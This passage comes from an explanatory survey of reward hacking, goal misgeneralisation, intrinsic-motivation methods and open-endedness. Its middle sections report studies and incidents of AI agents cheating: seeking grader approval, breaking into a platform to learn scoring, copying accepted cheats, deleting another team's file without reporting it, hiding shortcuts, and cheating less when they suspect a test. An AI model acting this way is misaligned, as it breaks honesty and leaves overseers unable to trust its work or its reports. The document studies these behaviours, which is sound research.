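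The designer only has to identify some acceptable outcome, which takes far less information than specifying a single outcome if acceptable outcomes are common. The paper suggests that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, which would make the requirement impossible to meet. Suppose instead that maximising an arbitrary reward gives a true score of about 0.001 and safety requires 0.5. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply.

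The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences have more structure than this. Anyone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad can infer that one in Bradford is bad too. The paper therefore clearly explains how competence could make a flawed objective dangerous, but it doesn't establish that specifying real objectives requires an impossible amount of information.

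Its other main result is more encouraging and resembles the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than an untrained policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the coin-collecting game from the first section, the reward was correct, but the agent learned to run to the right end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. The same researchers found this kind of failure in other games. In one, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

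In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This fix is easy once the designer knows that the coin's position is the problem. To find that out, the designer has to notice that two features always appear together, and a rich environment contains a huge number of such pairs.

Alex Turner argued more broadly in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that designers can't assume maximising reward will become an agent's goal. In the algorithms commonly used for language models, reward is a number that controls how strongly training reinforces what the network has just done. If running right led to the coin, training makes running right more likely, even if the network has no concept of reward.

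The argument does not rule out agents that pursue reward. If a network can predict how a program will mark its answer, and uses this to get a better mark, training will reinforce that behaviour too. The argument also applies less well to agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because the predicted reward directly guides each choice.

### Learning to please the grader

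A language model may have learned a lot about tests and marking, so training can teach it to aim for the grader's approval rather than for what users want. This is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what users want, so a model that aims to satisfy the grader will usually give the same answers as one that aims to satisfy users.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research separated the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often chose what the grader would reward. The run included no safety training, so this is evidence about what reinforcement learning can do by itself, and released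 models may behave differently.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how their test was scored.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work in many environments.

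A simplified count shows why this is plausible. Suppose training reinforces a habit once each time it leads to success. After 1,000 successes in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader checks could each have been reinforced 1,000 times. If those successes are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced only 10 times, while the general habit is still reinforced 1,000 times.

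Variety helped in CoinRun, which makes this prediction awkward. If the coin moves around, the agent has to learn that the coin matters. But if almost everything varies between tasks, the grader may be one of the few things that stay the same. Designers may therefore have to choose variations that separate the intended goal from the grader's approval as well as from accidental features such as the coin's position.

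Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

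Rejecting the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record. There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. It therefore makes sense to remove a detected cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

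### How often current models cheat

The newest models from some companies cheat much less than their predecessors on recent tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that agents attempt each variant five times.

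Gray Swan treats tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
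| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

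A model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more often elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

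The choice of test matters too. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but on peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code, which hid what the solutions were doing. The work took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

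Other models have concealed cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

### Cheating or misreading the instructions

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. The prompt said that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess", and only a win would score. The model could also access a chess engine, which calculates strong moves.

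The model used the engine in all 20 runs. It won 19 games and drew one, and its final answers never mentioned the engine. Most people would call this cheating, but Hoang points out that developers had trained the model to use tools, so it might treat those tools as part of its ability.

Hoang therefore defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without explicitly forbidding the engine. The model didn't use the engine in any of five new runs, and it lost every game. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", the model used the engine in only one of ten runs. With "Your own knowledge", one of the less successful definitions, it used the engine in three of ten.

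If the model had been pursuing only its score, it should have kept using the engine, since losing earned nothing. The result therefore suggests that it would follow a clear instruction even when that meant giving up reward. Alternatively, the definition may have made it more obvious that the researcher was testing for cheating, which might have reduced cheating as it did in peralice's test. Five runs with one model are too few to tell which explanation is right.

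The commenter Brendan Long replies that the experiment doesn't address the practical danger. Hoang could try 41 prompts and see which ones worked, but a user needs to know in advance that the model will do what they intend. This objection seems right for deployed agents. Knowing whether an agent misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it helps in working out what to fix, but both cause a problem for the user.

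*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) lets researchers study this more systematically. It plants loopholes in computing tasks so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent used one. Researchers can then vary how much information about the loopholes they include in the prompt, and test whether a warning also prevents hacks they didn't describe.

### Warning signs

As with shaping rewards, the clearest warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of the true objective doesn't. A sudden jump in reward is also worth checking, because the agent may have found a new strategy. Watching video of high-scoring runs can reveal the problem quickly, and ten seconds of it would have shown the boat circling in the lagoon.

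Some signs that an agent is exploiting a vague goal depend on the task. If a rubric rewards coverage, answers may become longer without becoming more useful. A coding agent may edit the tests or write code that recognises particular test inputs. If an agent cheats less when the prompt mentions testing, its ordinary test scores probably make it look better than it is.

Goal misgeneralisation has no such warning sign during training. Moving the coin or the green doormat can reveal it, but only if the designer thinks to change the right feature.

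### What the remedies cost

A held-out metric is a measure that plays no part in training. For the boat, this could be whether it finished the race and how long it took. The metric is useful only while it stays separate. If a team trains 50 agents and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has started to optimise that metric too, and it needs a new one. For tasks such as research, this may mean paying experts to grade the agent's work by hand.

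Held-out tests can also miss the same things as the original tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat by editing the tests or storing the expected answers. Adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases. However, a judge adds cost, and the agent could learn to fool it if its verdict becomes part of the reward.

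Punishing every detected cheat carries a similar risk, because an agent whose reward depends only on visible behaviour may learn to hide its cheating. Developers may therefore want to keep one detector out of training, even though this gives up a useful training signal.

Early stopping ends training before the true score starts to fall. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, stopping at d = 1 gives three quarters of the greatest possible improvement. A designer without a reliable measure of the true score may stop far too soon or too late. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues showed in 2023 that a designer who knows a limit on the difference between the proxy and the true reward can stop without risking a decline. A more cautious designer has to give up more of the possible improvement.

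Developers can also keep an agent close to a base policy by subtracting a penalty for unusual behaviour from its reward. The penalty discourages strange exploits, but also good new solutions. In their main experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer gives a more exact guarantee. For example, it can choose at random from the best 10% of the actions a base policy would take, as ranked by the proxy. No action is then more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm from any kind of action is at most ten times as high. This is reassuring only if the base policy is already very safe. The method also gives up the chance of finding an action much better than the base policy's best tenth.

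Another approach is to keep correcting the reward as the agent learns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well on the true objective as a reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but doesn't guarantee an improvement. Someone also has to supply the feedback, and for advice or research, judging the agent's new behaviour may be as hard as writing a good reward.

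## Giving the agent signals for choosing its own goals

All the methods so far start from a task, even if nobody can say exactly what success would look like. But the maker of a household robot often doesn't know what tasks it will be given. One owner will want towels folded, another will want lost keys found, and another will ask for something the maker never imagined. The maker can't write a reward for every task in advance. Planning the robot's lessons isn't much easier, because, as Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, a task that looks easy to a person is often hard for a robot.

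The designer can instead supply a rule for deciding what is worth practising. The rule computes a reward from the agent's own experience, such as how well it predicts what happens next, and researchers call this an intrinsic reward. If there is also an outside task, the agent usually receives a weighted sum:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

A larger β makes the agent explore more. Without an outside task, the intrinsic reward is all the agent gets.

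### Novelty, surprise and progress

The simplest intrinsic reward encourages novelty. The agent counts its visits N(s) to each state s, and a common formula sets the reward to 1/√N(s). The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent tends to move towards states it has rarely visited. This works well on a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so almost every state counts as new. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual substitute, a model that estimates how familiar a state is.

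Another approach pays for surprise. A network f predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward is the size of its mistake:

r_intrinsic = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, and φ condenses the next observation into a short list of numbers. The agent predicts familiar places well, so it gets little reward for visiting them.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score, yet in 75% of the Atari games one version of the agent scored more than an agent that acted at random. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended. The agents still learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

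Games can make this method look better than it would elsewhere, though, because people design them so that players see new things on the way to winning. Burda and colleagues suggest this is why curious agents so often scored well. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than one that acted randomly.

Learning progress pays for improvement:

r_intrinsic = error before − error now

Suppose a robot can choose between three activities, and its average prediction error in each has changed as follows over the past hour.

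| Activity | Error before | Error now | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: watching a still wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Learnable: pushing a ball | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Random noise: watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error will watch static forever, because static stays unpredictable. If the robot is rewarded for learning progress instead, it will push a ball until its errors in predicting the ball stop falling. The reward then ends, and the robot looks for something else.

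The robot has to compare its errors within one activity. If it compared its latest error with the previous one regardless of activity, turning from the static to the wall would look like progress of 0.88. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such a robot would learn to switch activities instead of getting better at any of them. The robot therefore needs a way to group similar experiences.

The same idea works for goals. If C(g) is the agent's estimated chance of reaching goal g, its competence progress is

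|C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

Taking the absolute value makes a fall count as much as a rise, so an agent that is losing a skill has a reason to go back and practise it.

### The noisy television

The static in the table is a version of the noisy television problem, in which a curious agent stops exploring because it has found something it can never predict. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace both the problem and the idea of rewarding a fall in prediction error to work Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine the same problem in a robot that keeps running fast into a wall. The laws of mechanics determine how it will bounce, but the robot can't measure everything it would need to predict the bounce.

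Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently with enough training.

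The television is harder to ignore when the agent has a remote control. An agent that predicts only the parts of the scene its own actions affect can ignore a television that runs by itself. But if the agent can change the channel, its actions affect the picture, so it has to predict the picture too.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the damage in several environments, including MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited during training. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers.

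| What earned intrinsic reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, for things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

One learning-progress agent uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the second learns to estimate how large the first network's error was before that network's latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this estimated earlier error minus the logarithm of the current error. Random static stays unpredictable, so the two errors are about equal and the reward is close to zero.

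Learning progress was hurt least by noise, but it was not the best choice without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times and the results varied widely. The collapse of plain prediction error, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and how uncertain that prediction will remain, then subtract this expected noise from the prediction error. The method did badly even when there was no noise. In their own grid world, however, it kept agents exploring when a television had nearly stopped agents that sought prediction error. The ranking of these methods clearly depends on the environment and on who tunes them.

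An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for activities it can't learn yet, just as it gets none for those it can never learn. A robot that hasn't learned to grip a jug makes no progress at pouring water, so it gets no more reward for trying to pour than for watching static. Designers therefore have the robot choose some activities at random, so that it tries pouring again after it has learned to grip.

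### The loop of an autotelic agent

An autotelic agent generates, chooses and practises its own goals (the word comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal"). Its training repeats five steps:

1. It samples a goal from a goal space, which is the set of all goals it can represent. The goal might be "the drawer is open".
2. It builds or looks up a success test, a small program that returns 1 if the drawer is open and 0 if not.
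3. It practises. The policy receives the goal along with the usual observation, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains it on the result of the test.
4. It updates its estimate of how often it reaches this goal, and of how much that has changed.
5. It chooses the next goal, favouring those with the most progress.

Suppose the agent has four goals. Its success rate has stayed at 98% for stacking two blocks and at zero for catching smoke. It has risen from 40% to 60% for opening the drawer and fallen from 70% to 60% for throwing a ball into a bucket. Progress, measured as the absolute change in success rate, is therefore 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.10. If the agent chooses at random a fifth of the time and otherwise in proportion to progress, it will practise opening the drawer about 58% of the time, throwing the ball 32%, and each of the other two goals 5%.

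In this loop, the agent uses intrinsic reward only to choose the goal. It then uses a pass-or-fail reward to learn to open the drawer, as it would if a person had set the task.

### A robot dog on a play mat

The progress rule in this loop draws heavily on 2007 work by Oudeyer and colleagues. Their robots chose actions rather than goals. The software sorted the robot's experiences into regions and split a region in two when it filled up. Each region had its own predictor and record of errors. Before acting, the robot looked up the region for each possible action and usually took the action whose region had shown the largest recent fall in prediction error.

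The first test used a toy and a simulated robot with wheels and a loudspeaker. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so its distance was trivial to predict. Sounds in a second range made the toy stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, and later moved on to those that made the toy stand still. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random throughout. On average over 100 runs, it learned the interesting part, where driving mattered, about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

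The Playground experiment put a real robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bite and bash. Its three sensors registered whether it could see a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot tried only to improve its predictions of these sensors, and nobody rewarded it for biting or bashing anything.

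In one run, the robot began with random actions, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. Later it studied one toy by moving its head, bit the toy it could bite, and finally hit the toy that would swing.

Each run took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a computer model from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. In every run the robot went through a period of biting the right toy repeatedly, and in 78% it did the same with bashing. In 34% it progressed from looking, to aimless biting and bashing, to biting and bashing the right toys.

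The order is less spontaneous than it sounds. A bite takes three numbers to specify and a bash takes four, so biting is simpler to explore, and it usually came first. The designers had also supplied both movements ready-made. The toys returned to rest after each action, so the robot never had to plan more than one step ahead. Still, no one told the robot which toy to bite or when to move on. A robot seeking prediction error might have spent all its time on something like the people walking past, whose movements also set off its swing sensor.

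### Twenty-five thousand goals

Tracking progress takes many runs when there are many goals. Suppose an agent has 25,000 goals and half a million practice runs. Testing every goal ten times would use 250,000 runs, and the results would soon be out of date. If the agent relies on its practice runs alone, it gets an average of 20 per goal over its whole training, which is too few to notice a trend. Designers have usually sorted the goals into groups by hand and tracked progress on each group instead.

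*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generalise across goals. The model takes a goal as input and predicts the agent's chance of success, and it trains on the outcomes of recent runs. The system also keeps older copies of the model, and it estimates progress at a goal by subtracting an old copy's prediction from the current one. Learning to grow one plant, for example, also raises the predicted chance of success for other plants, so the agent can estimate its progress at goals it has never tried.

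The test took place in a text-based world where an agent can pick things up, water seeds, and feed plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something essential, such as water. Only 25 goals (0.1%) involved raising a carnivore. An impossible goal is like the smoke in the earlier example, and the agent has to find out by failing that it's impossible.

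MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals that reached 90% success in every category. A version with hand-made groups learned faster, but its designers had put all the impossible goals in a separate group. When that version explored at random, it picked one of five groups, so a fifth of its random choices were carnivore goals, compared with one in a thousand for MAGELLAN, which picked from all the goals. An expert who knows which goals are possible still helps a great deal, but in most settings nobody knows this.

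Gaven and colleagues also checked predictions for goals the agent hadn't practised. MAGELLAN's estimated success rates were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for estimates based on the hand-made groups and 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN was least accurate on the carnivores, where it was off by 30 points.

### Building on what the agent can already do

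Choosing goals well doesn't make goals that take many actions easier to learn. Suppose a goal takes 30 actions in the right order, with ten actions to choose from at each step. An agent acting at random would succeed, on average, once in 10³⁰ attempts. If it already had ten useful skills and the goal took four of them in the right order, choosing among them at random would succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

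*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) turns each goal the agent has mastered into a skill of this kind. A language model plans, and a much smaller network controls the movements. To make a wooden pickaxe, the planner might call "collect wood", "place table" and so on, and the controller carries out each one. When the whole sequence succeeds, the system trains the controller on it as a single behaviour. Once the controller can make a pickaxe reliably, the planner can call "make wood pickaxe" as a skill when working towards harder goals.

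As in MAGELLAN, a trained predictor estimates which goals the controller can manage, and the planner chooses mostly from those. Every other goal keeps a small chance of being offered to the planner, because otherwise the controller would never practice a skill with a low estimate, and the estimate would stay low.

The researchers tested this in a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals. The score rewards breadth, so an agent that reaches every goal half the time scores 50, while one that always reaches half the goals and never the others scores roughly 9. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored 39.1. The next-best method, which started with skills learned from demonstrations, scored 27.6. A language model that chose every basic action itself scored 23.6, and an older two-level method scored 7.8. All four methods used MAGELLAN to pick goals, so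 the differences come from how they learned the skills.

The competing methods were ahead early on because HERAKLES has to train its controller first. The language model alone also finished ahead at making a wooden pickaxe, with 75% against 47% for HERAKLES. But when Carta and colleagues trained the agents to collect one piece of wood and then asked for four, HERAKLES succeeded 91% of the time and the language model alone 7%. Rewording the goals lowered HERAKLES's score by 16% and the best competing method's by only 10%, though HERAKLES stayed ahead overall.

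### What the designer still decides

Designers still shape the objectives of agents like these, although people sometimes describe the agents as having no objective from a designer. Gaven and colleagues explicitly define MAGELLAN's objective as the highest average success rate over all the goals in the goal space. In HERAKLES, the 17 goals and their success tests come from outside the agent, as Carta and colleagues acknowledge. The Playground robot had no list of goals, but its designers determined what it could get better at predicting by choosing its three sensors. If they had given it a microphone instead of the swing sensor, it would have had little reason to bash anything.

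When an agent chooses its own goals, the designer doesn't have to rank the tasks, plan the lessons or know which goals are possible. But someone still has to choose the goal space, the success test and the measure of progress, and each can fail.

When an agent has mastered all 17 goals in Crafter, its progress is zero on every goal, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Language can describe an unlimited number of goals, but a model that sets its own goals in language may still choose familiar or repeated ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model set its own tasks over many runs, with files for storing notes. Left alone, it wrote stock exercises from its training data: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. When it didn't record that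 it had finished a task, it set itself the same one again.

Users could steer the agent towards newer tasks, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. Nachkov and colleagues conclude that there is "no absolute open-endedness", though they expect training a model specifically to choose tasks would help. A more capable model would probably generate more varied tasks too. Other researchers try to maintain a supply of new tasks by searching for novelty directly or generating new environments.

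A success test is a proxy, so it can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a robot sets itself the goal "the room is tidy", and its test checks only that nothing is lying on the floor. The robot throws a toy out of the window and passes. The progress measure favours goals whose success rate is rising quickly, so the robot keeps practising throwing things out of the window until its success rate levels off, then moves on to another goal. In a system like HERAKLES, the planner could then use this behaviour as its "tidy the room" skill in larger plans.

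Chance can register as progress. Suppose the goal is "this coin lands heads", which the agent will achieve half the time however much it practises. If it compares its last ten tosses with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average, nearly as much as the real improvement at opening the drawer. Because the progress measure uses the absolute value of this difference, it counts both lucky and unlucky streaks as progress, and the agent keeps choosing the coin, as it would a noisy television. Comparing batches of 100 tosses cuts the average difference to about 0.06, but then the agent takes ten times as long to notice real improvement at any goal.

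Even a perfect measure of learning progress doesn't show whether what the agent learns is useful. For example, a robot could make a lot of progress by learning what happens when it drops plates from different heights. An owner who wants a useful robot therefore needs some way of building her own wishes into the system.

### From a person's purpose to a robot's drives

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) proposes adding the user's purposes to a robot's built-in needs, which include curiosity. A drive is a number that measures how urgent an unmet purpose is. It is zero when the robot has fulfilled the purpose and rises as the world gets further from fulfilling it. The robot works out for itself which actions reduce its drives.

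The user starts by saying what they want, and can add a picture. A language model restates the purpose and asks questions until the user agrees that it has understood. Another model divides the purpose into missions, each with a weight for its importance, and a third writes a drive for each mission as a line of code. For "arrange the apples by colour", the red apple belongs on the right of the table, where its position x is above 0.5, and the green apple belongs on the left. The drives for placing them are:

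red: max(0, 0.5 − x_red)
green: max(0, x_green − 0.5)

When the red apple is at 0.2, its drive is 0.3. Carrying the apple to 0.4 lowers the drive to 0.1, and the drive is zero anywhere past 0.5. The system also wrote a drive for holding each apple. The robot has one gripper, so the two holding drives can't both be zero while the apples are in different places, and the weights determine which takes priority.

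The researchers wrote 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table". They scored how close the system's final description came in meaning to one they had carefully written by hand, with 1 meaning identical. The raw requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding a picture helped, but only the versions with questions and answers scored high on all three tasks. In those versions, a picture mainly reduced the number of rounds of questions users needed, from about 4.5 to 3. Some cases without a picture took as many as 11 rounds.

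An expert then judged the missions and drives and found them mostly sound for the simpler tasks, but the drives for stacking cylinders by size failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues blame descriptions that were still ambiguous after the dialogue. They noticed that the drives stayed essentially the same from run to run when the description was clear, but varied when it was ambiguous. The robot could therefore compare two runs and, if they disagree, ask another question before it moves.

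In the final test, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. It settled into doing this in three or four steps, close to the minimum, and did much better than a robot that followed novelty alone. This shows that the drives can direct a robot through a short task with a clear end. The tests don't cover the harder case of a robot that spends months choosing its own goals while its owner's purposes keep it useful.

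Drives are also proxies, so a robot can satisfy one without doing what the user wants. The drive for the red apple is zero at any position past 0.5, including positions past the edge of the table, so a robot could satisfy it by knocking the apple onto the floor. The user approved a description in words and never saw the formula. Before the robot acts on a new drive, it would be sensible to compute the drive's value for a few situations the user can judge, including one with the apple on the floor.

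## Measuring progress when there is no end point

A household robot that keeps choosing its own goals has no end point, so its progress can't be measured by the distance left to go. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that measuring closeness to an ambitious goal can do more harm than good, because the steps that lead to the goal often look nothing like it. This would apply if the robot's owner picked a very ambitious goal, such as running the whole house, and tracked how close the robot got.

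### When the goal points the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when it points a search in the wrong direction. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. If you measure progress by how far apart your fingers are, you will keep pulling and stay stuck, because you have to push your fingers together first to get out.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards behaviour unlike anything that came before. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of neural networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. The designer describes each network's behaviour x with a few numbers. Its score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μ_k, in the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

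ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k

Suppose the networks control a two-legged robot that can't yet walk. Rewarding distance would favour the robot that falls furthest forward, which probably won't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way. Once it has found a few ways to fall, the only new behaviour left is to stay up for a moment.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze in a fixed time. One version of the search scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. The novelty version scored each robot by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots. A third version scored robots at random.

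| What earned a high score | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Chance | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while aiming for the exit needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, which had dead ends close to the exit, aiming for the exit worked no better than random scoring.

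Novelty search's success depended heavily on the maze's walls, though. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for the exit solved it in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new by crossing the empty space outside in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used a task with a much larger range of possible solutions and found that novelty alone had no advantage over an ordinary objective. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise warns that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

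Novelty search can still work when the space of possible behaviours is large. Lehman and Stanley also described each run by 200 positions along the route instead of one, which allows far more behaviours, and novelty search still solved the harder maze about as quickly. It did much worse, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs, when they described behaviour only by distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could look identical. Novelty search seems to have done poorly in the open maze because novel behaviour was too easy to produce.

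Describing a robot's behaviour by where it finishes also hints at the task, because the exit is a point in the maze. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* notes that the designer has to know which features of behaviour matter for the task, although not how they matter. When there is a task, it makes sense to combine novelty with an objective, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does to keep the search from exploring irrelevant differences. Without a task, the designer needs another way to specify which new behaviours count.

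### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, answer this with an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as a series of aircraft designs or a robot's skills at successive stages of training. The observer tries to predict what is coming. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

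for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. This rules out the noisy television. Static stops being novel once the observer learns that every pattern is equally likely, because later static is then no harder to predict than earlier static. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels stays novel, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help anyone predict the next one.

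Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of aircraft designs might teach an engineering student a great deal but a mouse nothing. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a world with 25 billion possible task variants, where novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits in the tasks and in the size of the agent's network, and call AdA open-ended with a horizon of about one month. Tierra, a 1992 simulation in which small programs competed to copy themselves, evolved parasites and defences against them, but Lehman and Stanley report that such early artificial worlds also struggled to keep producing anything new.

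Observers can watch a system for only a limited time, so in practice they can use this definition to show that the system has stopped being open-ended, but not that it will never stop.

### Information that earns reward

A dishwashing robot could meet this definition by inventing ever more elaborate ways to juggle plates. Each trick might surprise its owner yet make sense given the earlier ones, even if the robot got no better at washing dishes. Zhu and Van Roy raise this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026), arguing that output can be novel and learnable without giving the agent any information that improves its performance.

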